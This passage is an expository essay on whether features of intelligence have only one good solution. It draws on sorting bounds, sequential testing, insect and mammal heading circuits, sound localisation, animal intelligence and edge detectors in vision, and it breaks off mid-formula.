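# Which Features of Intelligence Might Have Only One Good Solution, and What That Means for Designing AI Systems

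## What it means for a problem to have only one good solution

Systems with separate origins sometimes solve the same problem in much the same way, which researchers call convergence. Eyes evolved many times in separate lineages. Artificial neural networks trained to label photographs, without using recordings from any brain, contain units that respond to edges much as cells in a monkey's visual cortex do. Such cases raise the question of whether the problem has only one good solution, which any system that solves it well must reach, or whether a quite different system could have done as well. If there is only one, engineers can predict some features of an AI system before anyone builds it, but if there are many, they have to choose among them.

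Here, a solution is a way of doing a task well, and a constraint is anything that rules solutions out: the task itself, the data, limits on energy, time or size, the system's design, or the way it learns. Even with these definitions, "only one good solution" can mean several things. Two problems from mathematics help to separate these meanings, because mathematicians have proved what the best possible result is for each.

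### Two worked problems

No method can guarantee to sort five weights in fewer than seven weighings on a balance that shows only which of two weights is heavier. Five weights can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each weighing has two outcomes, so six weighings can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, while seven can distinguish up to 128. For n items, the same argument gives a lower bound of log₂(n!) weighings, rounded up.

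Seven weighings are also enough, using a method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959. You weigh two pairs, then weigh the heavier weight from each pair against the other. These three weighings put three of the weights in order and show that a fourth is lighter than the heaviest of them. You then place the fifth weight among the three in two weighings, comparing it with the middle one first. Finally, you place the fourth weight among the others that are lighter than the heaviest of the original three. There are at most three of these, so two more weighings are enough.

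Two textbook methods need eight comparisons to sort five items in the worst case. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and interleaves the results. Binary insertion builds up a sorted list one item at a time and finds each new item's place by repeated halving. Despite these differences, their worst cases take the same number of comparisons at every length. For a thousand items, both need 8,977, and the proven lower bound is 8,530. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) puts mergesort's excess over the bound at roughly half a comparison per item. The Ford–Johnson method comes closer and meets the bound for lists of up to 11 items. So several good algorithms can exist for a problem even when there is a proven limit on how few comparisons it takes.

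Which sorting method is best depends on which operations are counted besides comparisons. Inserting an item into a stored list means shifting the items after it, so binary insertion can need about half a million shifts to sort a thousand items, while mergesort copies items about ten thousand times. Binary insertion is therefore no longer a good solution if shifts are counted too.

A lower bound also does not guarantee that any method reaches it. The lower bound for sorting 16 items is 45 comparisons, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth conjectured that 45 would be enough, but Stober and Weiß showed by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is 46. The Ford–Johnson method is not always the best either, since other methods use fewer comparisons at infinitely many list lengths, the smallest known being 47.

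The second problem has a tidier answer. Someone hands over a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and the task is to decide which, with as few tosses as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general rule for such choices during the Second World War, for the testing of military equipment. After each observation x, compute how probable it was under hypothesis 1 and divide by how probable it was under hypothesis 0. Multiply these ratios together as the observations come in:

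λ = f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁) × f₁(x₂)/f₀(x₂) × …

The test stops and accepts hypothesis 1 when the likelihood ratio λ reaches an upper threshold B, stops and accepts hypothesis 0 when λ falls to a lower threshold A, and otherwise continues with another observation. The thresholds depend on the error rates one is willing to accept. Let α be the chance of accepting hypothesis 1 when 0 is true, and β the chance of the opposite mistake. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives inequalities that lead to the close approximations B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). If both error rates are 5%, B = 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A = 1/19, so the test stops when the evidence favours either hypothesis by 19 to 1.

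For the coin, each head doubles λ and each tail halves it. A lead of four heads brings λ only to 16, and a lead of five brings it to 32, so the rule is to stop when either heads or tails is five ahead. This takes about 14 tosses on average and gives the wrong answer about 3% of the time. Fixing the number of tosses in advance requires about 30 for the same accuracy.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no rule with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The proof does not rule out a different rule that does equally well. According to the reference article *Sequential Analysis*, Bartky published a "multiple sampling" scheme in 1943 that closely resembles a special case of Wald's theory, and statisticians in Britain were doing related work at the same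 time.

But the proof covers only two precisely stated hypotheses. If the coin is in fact fair, the average number of tosses rises from 14 to 25. In other problems, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the sequential test can need more observations on average than a fixed plan when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. Kiefer and Weiss therefore posed a different problem, keeping the worst of these averages as low as possible. Lorden's solution, which runs two one-sided tests side by side, is a different rule from Wald's.

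"Only one good solution" therefore always means "only one under these constraints". The sorting bound, too, no longer holds if a method can read the digits of the numbers instead of only comparing them. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this point for search methods in the 1990s. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally. One method can beat another only on some restricted set of problems, so anyone who calls a solution the best has to name that set.

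### The same in what respect?

There are several ways to carry out Wald's rule for the coin. One can multiply the ratios, add up their logarithms, or forget about probability and count how far heads is ahead. All three lead to the same decision after the same toss. Whether they are one solution or three depends on the level of description, and four levels matter for the cases where researchers have claimed convergence:

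- behaviour: which outputs the system gives for which inputs
- algorithm: the steps by which it gets from one to the other
- representation: the pattern of internal activity by which it encodes an input
- wiring: the physical parts and their connections

Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, retells an old joke that shows how different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 30 and 20 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 120. How far does the bird fly before the trains meet? One can add up the ever shorter legs of its flight, or notice that the trains meet after two hours, so the bird covers 240 miles. In the joke, John von Neumann adds up the legs almost instantly and is embarrassed to learn that there was an easier way.

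Dennett uses numbers and numerals as his example for representation. He argues that nobody should be surprised if beings on another planet use the same arithmetic as people do, because only that arithmetic is right. But it would be incredible if they also used the same numerals, since any other symbol would work as well as "5".

Different wiring can produce the same behaviour in jellyfish. To escape, some jellyfish have to contract the whole rim of the bell at once, without a central brain to coordinate it. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* (Prescott, 2007) describes two ways they do this. *Aglantha* has giant nerve fibres that carry an impulse around the rim in a few milliseconds. In the much larger *Polyorchis*, the impulse is slower but changes shape as it travels, and the muscles it reaches later respond to the changed shape after a shorter delay, so the whole rim still contracts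 at once. Biologists use the term degeneracy for cases like this, where several internally different solutions perform the same task equally well.

Two systems with the same wiring, in the same state, will behave alike, but similar behaviour doesn't imply the same wiring. So evidence for convergence at one level often doesn't support a claim about another. For example, two programs that both return sorted lists have converged in behaviour, but an observer who sees only the lists learns very little about how either program works.

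### Four possibilities for a trait

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins turned the question into a prediction about brains and artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a number that depends on that sum. A layer is a group of units that receives inputs from the previous group and sends its outputs to the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts so that the network scores better on a stated goal, such as naming the object in a photograph.

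Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, picture all possible settings of the weights as a landscape in which height stands for performance. If there is a single peak, all the good solutions lie close together, and any system that performs well must have roughly the same features. If there are many scattered peaks, a system's features depend mostly on where its search happened to begin. This picture gives four possibilities for an evolved trait.

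| | Good solutions that could exist | What evolution produced | Should a trained network resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One kind, by one evolutionary path | That kind, once | Yes |
| Convergent | One kind, by many paths | That kind, in several distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several kinds | Only one of them, by historical accident | No |
| Multiple | Several kinds | Several of them | No |

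The last column follows from treating network training as a new search for a solution. If all the good solutions are alike, the search ends near the brain's solution even though it started elsewhere and used other means. If good solutions differ, nothing steers the network toward the one brains use, and a close resemblance would be luck.

A unique trait and a contingent trait look the same in nature, because in both cases every animal that can do the task does it in one way. Even if a structure has stayed the same over a very long time, that doesn't show it is the only good solution, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge. The lineage may have had too few genetic resources, or too rigid a pattern of development, to evolve an alternative. An engineer's network doesn't have those particular limits, so we have no reason to expect the same structure in it unless the task itself rules out the alternatives.

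With neural networks, researchers can rerun the search for a solution under different conditions, which they can't do with natural history. Cao and Yamins divide those conditions into the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the objective that training improves, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. The rough counterparts in an animal are anatomy, fitness, and the combination of evolution with development and learning. By changing one condition at a time, researchers can see which of them the outcome depends on.

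Cao and Yamins think that object recognition lies near the single-peak end, because networks trained only on labelled images predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain. They expect hard tasks to lie nearer that end than easy ones. They say that two systems that solve such a task will be similar in "functionally relevant ways" but may differ in irrelevant ones. But if researchers decide which differences are irrelevant only after comparing the systems, no result could count against this claim.

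### Minsky's sparseness and Dennett's forced moves

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made an older argument for convergence in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that people could talk with intelligent aliens because both would think in similar ways, partly because every problem-solver has to manage limited space, time and materials. His other reason was what he called the sparseness principle. When two relatively simple processes produce similar results, the results will tend to be identical, because there are no other simple ideas that do almost the same job as a simple and useful one.

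Minsky based this on an experiment with Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer that follow a short table of rules for reading, writing and moving along a tape of symbols. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began to list all possible Turing machines, smallest first, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did something interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer by one, so in effect they were counting. Minsky named these A-machines. He supposed that B-machines, which count in a similar but not identical way, must also exist, but that they are so much more complex that any search starting from simple processes would find many A-machines first.

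Minsky's explanation is that a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, while there are only a few small sets of rules. Most slightly altered versions of those consequences therefore have no small set of rules behind them. Try to leave the number 4 out of arithmetic, for instance. Either everything goes wrong or one ends up with the old numbers under new names. Try to make 139 and 145 the same number, and 6 has to equal 0 and 4 + 5 has to equal 3. (That system is consistent, and clocks use one like it, but it is no good for counting sheep.)

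Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and for anything beyond arithmetic that seems right. A few thousand machines is a small sample, and all of them were written in one notation; another would rank processes differently by simplicity. His evidence that B-machines are remote was that he had not found any. He only suspected that ideas of objects, causes and goals are as isolated as counting is, and he accepted that the argument might hold only for the early stages of a mind's evolution. Still, it suggests how convergence could happen without any pressure toward the best solution. If searches begin with simple things, and few simple things are useful, then separate searches will find the same useful ones.

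Dennett took up Minsky's principle and added terms from chess. A forced move is the only move that staves off disaster. The rules permit others, but any player can see that they lose. He argues that having a metabolism is a forced move for living things, since complex molecules break down and anything that can't replace them will not last. He calls a solution like eyes a good trick. Plants do perfectly well without eyes, but for a creature that moves about in a clear, well-lit medium, sight provides information about distant things with so little effort that one should expect it to evolve again and again. Prescott defines forced moves as outcomes that strong task constraints impose, and good tricks as robust, fairly general solutions to common problems.

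Dennett distinguishes deep reasons for forced moves from shallow ones, which anticipates the difference between the unique and the contingent. Deep reasons come from physics, mathematics or logic and hold for everyone, while shallow reasons come from history. For example, several keyboard layouts were once possible, but after an early choice QWERTY became a practical necessity. Within a lineage, a shallow reason is as binding as a deep one, but it gives no grounds for expecting the same feature in a machine built from scratch.

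Prescott applied these ideas to the question of whether a robot should have a special component that settles conflicts between competing actions. Jellyfish largely manage without one. Animals with a front end and two matching sides have a central cluster of nerve cells, and he suggests that their body plan may have forced it. In vertebrates, he thinks, centralised selection may have been a forced move because it limits the wiring needed as brains grow. Both claims are tentative because this evolutionary history happened only once.

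### How researchers test such claims

Proof is the strongest and rarest kind of evidence. It applies when someone can state the task and constraints exactly, as Wald and Wolfowitz did, and it covers even systems that nobody has built yet.

In other cases, researchers look for independent origins, so they have to rule out copying. In Dennett's numerals example, aliens who wrote "5" would be evidence of contact, because a shared feature that has no reason behind it points to a common source. Independence is also a matter of degree. Cao and Yamins stress that the networks that best predicted the activity of the monkey's neurons came from computer scientists who wanted to win image-labelling contests and knew hardly any neuroscience, but they concede that those networks descend from models that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier.

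With artificial systems, researchers can also repeat the search by training the same network many times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They can then count how often a feature appears. A feature that appears in only one run out of ten is hardly the only good solution. If it appears in all ten, it may still be caused by something the runs share, such as the architecture, so the next step is to change the constraints one at a time and see when the feature disappears.

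Testing whether two systems have reached the same solution requires a measure of similarity, and a flexible enough measure will make any two large systems look somewhat alike. A similarity score therefore means little without a chance baseline, which is the score two unrelated systems would get on the same measure. The monkey work that Cao and Yamins describe included comparisons with untrained networks, layers matched to the wrong brain area, and neurons from other parts of the brain. All of these predicted the recorded activity significantly worse than the matching layer of the trained network did.

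## Problems that evolution solved more than once

Flies and mammals keep track of which way they are facing. Barn owls and gerbils locate sounds by comparing what reaches their two ears, and crows, apes and octopuses can all use tools. At least part of each ability evolved separately in the different animals. Flies and mammals seem to use much the same algorithm to track heading, while owls and gerbils use different codes to locate sounds. For intelligence, nobody yet knows which features of the brain to compare.

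### Keeping track of heading

An animal can keep track of which way it is facing in the dark by adding up its turns. To do this, its brain must store an angle that stays the same while the animal stands still and changes by the right amount when the animal turns.

Mammals have head direction cells, neurons that each fire most when the animal faces a particular direction. Fruit flies have compass neurons, whose branches form a ring in the brain. A single bump of activity moves around this ring as the fly turns. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, recorded these neurons in flies walking on a ball in darkness. When a fly stopped, the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds.

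Theorists had described a circuit that would behave like this, the ring attractor, decades before anyone found one in a brain. Its neurons can be drawn in a circle, ordered by the heading each responds to most. Each neuron excites those with similar preferred headings and inhibits those with different ones. Once a few neighbours are active, they keep each other active and silence the rest, so a single bump of activity persists without any input. Because the strength of a connection depends only on the angle between the two neurons, the bump can rest anywhere on the circle.

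Two more sets of neurons move the bump, one for left turns and one for right. Each set receives the bump's position from the main ring and sends its output back to a point slightly further around the ring, in its own direction. When the animal is still, the two sets are equally active and their effects cancel out. When it turns left, the left-turn set fires more strongly and excites the neurons just ahead of the bump, so the bump keeps moving until the turn ends.

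In the version that Noorman and colleagues analysed, the connection from a neuron with preferred heading θₖ to one with preferred heading θⱼ has the strength

J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)

Here J_I is a constant inhibition, J_E sets the strength of the local excitation and v is the turning speed. When the bump is centred on the heading ψ, the input it sends to a neuron at θ is, apart from a constant, proportional to J_E cos(θ − ψ) + v sin(θ − ψ). If v is zero, this input peaks at ψ, so the bump sustains itself where it is. If v is positive, the two terms add up to a cosine peaking at ψ + δ, where tan δ = v/J_E. The bump therefore keeps moving towards a peak slightly ahead of it, and the peak is further ahead when the turn is faster.

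*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) showed how a second population of neurons, which carries the fly's turning speed, moves the bump of activity in darkness. The fly needs surprisingly few neurons for this. In a small ring, the bump should drift into a handful of favoured positions, and slow turns should fail to move it. Noorman and colleagues saw no sign of either problem in several of their flies. They then proved that a ring of N neurons can hold a bump at any angle if the local excitation has one of N − 3 exact values. A ring of six neurons has three such values, and at any value in between, the bump drifts into favoured positions again. So even one algorithm can have several separate good settings.

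The evidence from mammals is less complete. According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, their head direction cells lie in several brain regions and form no visible ring. The cells keep firing without input, and the animal's movements update their activity even in darkness. When the animal enters a new place, the cells' preferred directions all shift together. A ring attractor would produce all of this, but when Noorman and colleagues wrote, nobody had been able to measure how these cells connect. Flies and mammals therefore share a representation and probably an algorithm, but whether they share the same wiring is an open question.

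### Deriving the ring from the task

Some of this similarity is unavoidable. Headings return to their starting point after 360 degrees, so the brain states that encode them must also form a closed loop. Otherwise, a tiny turn at some heading would make the code change abruptly.

Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, began with this requirement and added that the circuit must work equally well in every direction and pass on as little noise as possible. They considered circuits of eight neurons, because many insects have eight columns of compass neurons. Many circuits meet the first two requirements. Their activity patterns are sums of waves with one, two or more peaks around the ring. Each extra wave lets through more noise, and if total activity is limited, the signal also gets weaker relative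 to the noise, so the best circuit sustains a single wave.

That leaves seven candidates, with one to seven peaks. With two or six peaks, the neurons fall into two unconnected groups that can't jointly hold an angle. With four, they can encode position along only one axis. The circuits with one, three, five and seven peaks all work, but they are the same circuit with the neurons numbered differently. These three requirements therefore leave one best wiring pattern, in which the strength of the connection between two neurons follows a cosine of the angle between them.

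To test this, the researchers counted the excitatory and inhibitory paths between compass neurons in two insects. The locust's pattern was very close to a cosine. The fly's pattern also fitted a cosine reasonably well, but the counts varied so much that other shapes would fit too, and the fly's bump is narrower than the theory predicts. The paper also offers an ingenious explanation for the number eight, although the researchers already knew the number when they proposed it. Cells multiply by splitting in two, so producing a power of two takes the simplest genetic instructions, and eight is the smallest power of two that gives a working ring.

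An earlier study, *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (Cueva, Wang and colleagues, 2019), let training determine the form of the circuit. The network began as 100 artificial units with random connections. It received its starting heading, and then only its turning speed every 25 milliseconds. Training reduced the error in its heading estimate and penalised high activity. Of the 88 units that were active after training, some responded to heading alone, like compass neurons. Others responded to heading together with turns in one direction, like the neurons that shift the bump. Units excited those with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones.

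Cueva and colleagues then cut connections to see what each group did. Without output from the compass units, the bump vanished. Without output from the clockwise shifters, it drifted anticlockwise even at zero turning speed, because nothing opposed the anticlockwise shifters. With both sets of shifters cut off, it stayed in place.

A network has none of a fly's genes, so shared ancestry can't explain this result. The result does depend partly on the task, because the researchers trained the network to output the sine and cosine of its heading, which already places the answer on a circle. But they did not ask for separate units to hold the angle (compass units) and to shift it (shifters), and the network developed both. Networks trained on slow turns had more compass units, and networks trained on fast turns had more shifters. Some details also differed from the fly. Each shifter in the model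 excited several compass units, while each shifting neuron in the fly connects to only one compass neuron.

Real insects also differ in such details. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the wiring of the fly and the locust and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's pattern of inhibition lets its ring respond faster to a turn, while extra connections make the locust's ring more tolerant of noise. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, studied the next stage, where an insect compares its heading with the direction it wants to go. They reduced the fly's steering circuit to five rules and found them "surprisingly permissive". Even an irregular circuit can satisfy them, so insects may steer in the same way with different wiring.

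The similarity between flies and mammals also depends on which features are compared. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues describe the mammalian code as fundamentally different because it uses many more neurons. They suspect the difference has to do with navigation, since many insects steer by the sun's polarised light or the Milky Way, which are the same everywhere, while rodents use local landmarks and need a code they can re-anchor in each new place. If so, flies and mammals have converged on a way of storing and updating an angle, but not on the rest of the system.

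### Locating a sound with two ears

A sound from the right reaches the right ear first, and the animal can use the delay before it reaches the left ear to estimate where the sound came from. The maximum delay depends on the size of the head.

Treat the head as a ball of radius r with an ear at each side. If a distant source lies directly to one side, the sound travels an extra distance r past the near ear to draw level with the middle of the head. It then follows the surface a quarter of the way round, a distance of πr/2, to the far ear. With c for the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second, this gives

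maximum delay = r(1 + π/2)/c

That is about 656 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a human head with a radius of 8.75 centimetres, and about 112 for a gerbil-sized head with a radius of 1.5 centimetres. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, give 690 microseconds for humans and 120 for gerbils, so a ball is a decent approximation of the head.

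The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 that the brain turns the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other into a map. In his model, each neuron in a row fires most when signals from the two ears reach it together. The nerve fibres leading to these neurons act as delay lines, because signals take longer to travel along some than along others. If a neuron's fibre from the left ear is 100 microseconds slower than its fibre from the right, the neuron responds best to sounds that reach the left ear 100 microseconds early. This difference varies along the row, so the position of the most active neuron indicates where the sound is. The barn owl's brain fits the model well, and for half a century most researchers assumed that mammals worked the same way.

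Recordings from small mammals didn't fit the idea of a map, because many of their neurons responded best to delays between the ears that were longer than the animal's head can produce. The neurons seemed to form two broad groups, one for each side, and the relative strength of the groups' firing seemed to encode the direction of the sound.

A neuron tuned to a delay the animal never hears can still be useful, because its firing can change steeply across the delays the animal does hear. A 500-hertz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds, and as the delay between the ears changes, a neuron's firing rises and falls roughly like a cosine with the same period. A gerbil's delays run from −120 to +120 microseconds, which is only 6% of a cycle each way. If a neuron's firing peaks at zero delay, it drops by less than 4% across that range, and by the same amount for left and right. If the peak is instead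 a quarter of a cycle away, at 500 microseconds, the firing climbs from about 32% of its maximum to 68% as the sound moves from one side to the other.

Two such groups would not be enough for a person listening to a tone of 1,000 hertz. The tone repeats every 1,000 microseconds, and the range of possible delays between a person's ears is longer than that. If the groups peaked a quarter of a cycle to either side of zero, at +250 and −250 microseconds, each would respond the same way to a delay of 200 microseconds as to one of 300, so telling those delays apart would require neurons with other peaks.

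Harper and McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. They assumed that an animal should encode the delays it naturally meets as accurately as possible, and used a model of noisy neurons to find which delays the neurons should be tuned to. For small heads or low frequencies, the best code tends towards two groups of neurons tuned outside the range of possible delays. For large heads or high frequencies, it is neurons tuned to delays spread evenly inside that range. For humans, the best code changes from the first to the second at about 400 hertz. The owl's head is not large, but owls use delays in sounds of several thousand hertz, and at those frequencies the best code in the theory is a spread like the one Jeffress described.

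So owls and gerbils may have evolved the best solutions to two different problems. The theory gives one arrangement for each combination of head size and sound frequency, so locating sounds seems to have several good solutions only when the description of the task leaves those details out.

Harper and McAlpine later tested the theory with two colleagues in the 2014 study, using recordings from five mammals. For each animal, the theory gives a frequency below which most neurons should have peaks outside the possible range.

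| Animal | Maximum delay (microseconds) | Boundary frequency (hertz) | Peaks outside the range, below the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 48 of 56 |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 28 of 34 |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 69 of 94 |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 29 of 40 |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 51 of 78 |

All five fit, and in every case the excess is too large to be due to chance. The theory also predicts that, as the frequency rises in animals with larger heads, there should first be a single group around zero delay, then two groups inside the range, then an even spread. The macaque recordings roughly follow this order. Below 200 hertz there were two outer groups, between 200 and 400 a single central one, and between 600 and 800 a clear dip in the middle. From 1,000 hertz upwards, the peaks were statistically indistinguishable from an even spread. The macaque thus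 seems to use several codes for the same cue, depending on the frequency.

The evidence for these intermediate stages is weaker. In the guinea pig and the cat, it rests on groups of 14 to 28 measurements, and the results are barely statistically significant. The changes come at higher frequencies than predicted in the cat, and at lower frequencies than predicted in the guinea pig and the macaque. Harper and colleagues suggest that cats, as predators, concentrate on what lies straight ahead, but they offered this explanation after seeing the data.

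Other research suggests that these codes have to handle more than delay. *Spatial cue reliability drives frequency tuning in the barn Owl's midbrain* (Cazettes, Fischer and Pena, 2014) reports that the owl's neurons respond to different sound frequencies depending on the location they represent, favoring those at which the head distorts the cue least from one setting to another. *Neurons in primary auditory cortex represent sound source location* (Wood, Town and Bizley, 2019) reports that, in ferrets, the firing pattern of the whole population gave a more accurate reading of a sound's position than two channels did. Two channels may be enough to describe how a small mammal first measures the delay, but not what its cortex later does with it.

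### Intelligence in birds, mammals and octopuses

Flexible intelligence is a much vaguer concept than heading or sound direction, which are single quantities, and most of the evidence for it is behavioural. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive thieves to protect their stored food. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 300 million years ago.

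Both birds and mammals rely heavily on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, for learning, memory and problem-solving. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles* describes how much of the mammalian pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in layers, while birds have clusters of neurons instead. Some birds can still bend a wire into a hook, so that kind of problem-solving does not require layers.

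Bird and mammal brains differ in anatomy, but some of their connections match. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* gives the example of field L2, a region of the zebra finch brain. Neurons in field L2 and in layer 4 of the mammalian cortex both receive input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and they express some of the same genes. Birds and mammals may have inherited this arrangement from their common ancestor or evolved it separately.

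Three studies published together in *Science* in 2025 tried to find out which. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al.) catalogued the cell types in the chicken's pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron were shared. The excitatory neurons were similar in the hippocampus but had diverged in other regions.

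*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker et al.) compares cell types by their enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. It uses neural networks trained to recognise each cell type's enhancer patterns, and compares those patterns across species. Here too the inhibitory neurons matched well and the excitatory ones only to varying degrees. The closest match among the excitatory neurons was between those in the mesopallium, a region of the bird brain, and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

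In the third study, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked when and where the neurons of the sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent functions came from different regions and appeared at different times. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved similar sensory circuits independently.

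The studies suggest that both groups inherited many of the same parts, above all the inhibitory neurons, and then evolved some similar circuits from them by different routes. Zaremba and colleagues also found that two regions of the chicken's pallium that start out apart come to use increasingly similar genes late in development, so neurons that use the same genes don't necessarily have the same origin. None of the three studies measured intelligence, and results from chickens may not hold for crows. The studies can provide evidence about whether certain circuits evolved twice, but not about whether an animal needs them to be intelligent.

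Octopuses are far more distant relatives. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they can remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. They have no pallium, and most of their neurons are in their arms, so flexible behaviour doesn't require a vertebrate forebrain. But researchers know too little about how octopuses solve problems to say whether their algorithms resemble those of crows or apes.

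### What human ancestry can't show

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of human intelligence doesn't count as another data point showing that intelligence isn't too hard to evolve. Whether human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who studies their own ancestry will find that it led to intelligence, because the other planets have nobody on them to look.

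In Wald's test for the coin, an observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change their relative odds. Echolocation can change the odds because observers can exist without it. If one hypothesis says that it evolves on every planet with observers like us and another says that it evolves on 1% of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second by 100.

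Intelligence also evolved outside the human line, in octopuses that use tools and crows that make them. A species studying its own origins wouldn't necessarily share its planet with such animals, so their existence is evidence that this level of ability isn't extremely hard to evolve from a worm with simple nerves. It isn't evidence that human-level intelligence is easy to evolve, since there is only one known case. But having only one case doesn't necessarily mean the last step was hard, because the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have already caused mass extinctions, and all the other human species are gone.

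The argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. So far, Shulman and Bostrom have used the self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some kind. The rival self-indication assumption also gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under that assumption, the fact that humans exist already favours, by an enormous factor, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, and the evidence from the octopus adds little. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable.

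That argument is about how hard intelligence is to evolve, but it also affects claims that there is only one way to build it. Humans would find whatever brain structures their lineage happened to use at every stage of their ancestry. That ancestry would look the same whether a layered cortex was essential to intelligence or an accident. Birds show that intelligence doesn't require the layers, at least up to the level of a crow.

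### How separate are separate lineages?

However, octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons and many genes from their common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom say neurons evolved only once in Earth's history and so might have been very hard to evolve. Even traits that evolved separately can depend on shared inheritance. Eyes, for example, have separate origins and different anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share control genes, such as PAX6, that the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure inheritance may have made intelligence possible in all three lineages, and evolving it may have taken extraordinary luck.

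Shulman lists three remaining possibilities in lecture slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, giving all its descendants the same head start. Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's or crow's brain may run on algorithms that can't be extended to a human level, just as a chess program can beat any person but is useless for other tasks.

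Shared inheritance weakens any claim that a common feature is the only good solution, because it gives separate lineages a reason to end up alike that has nothing to do with the task. Neurons that excite and inhibit each other are well suited to forming a ring attractor, and an animal that computed with something else might store its heading differently. Cueva and colleagues' network doesn't rule this out, because its units are simplified neurons too. Conclusions drawn from differences between lineages are less affected, because shared inheritance can't explain those differences. Birds and mammals began with the same ancestral pallium and many of the same cell types, but only mammals evolved a layered neocortex.

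## Edge detectors in eyes and image networks

The best-known resemblance between brains and image networks is that both contain edge detectors. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats, and later of monkeys. V1 is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons hardly responded to diffuse light but fired strongly when a bar or edge appeared at a particular place and angle.

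A short formula, the Gabor filter, approximates what such a neuron computes:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) × cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

Here x and y are positions in the image, f is the number of light and dark cycles per unit of length, and θ is the direction in which the wave runs. The first factor makes the filter fade away from its centre, so it covers only a small patch. The second gives it stripes of one width and one orientation. The filter's response is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's brightness multiplied by the filter's value there. With f = 0.5, the response to a matching pattern of stripes falls to about 71% when the pattern is turned by 15 degrees, to 27% at 30 degrees, and to almost nothing at right angles.

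According to Cao and Yamins, models built from a full set of these filters have described V1 very well, although neuroscientists now know that they are a bit too simple.

### Edges from a sparse code

The formula describes the filters but doesn't explain why a brain should have them. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that similar filters follow from two requirements on a code for natural images. The code should preserve the information in the image and be sparse, meaning only a few units are active for any one image.

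They described each patch of an image I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ. The patterns are the same for every image, while the weights aᵢ, which stand for the activity of the neurons, change from one image to the next. Training lowers the cost

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

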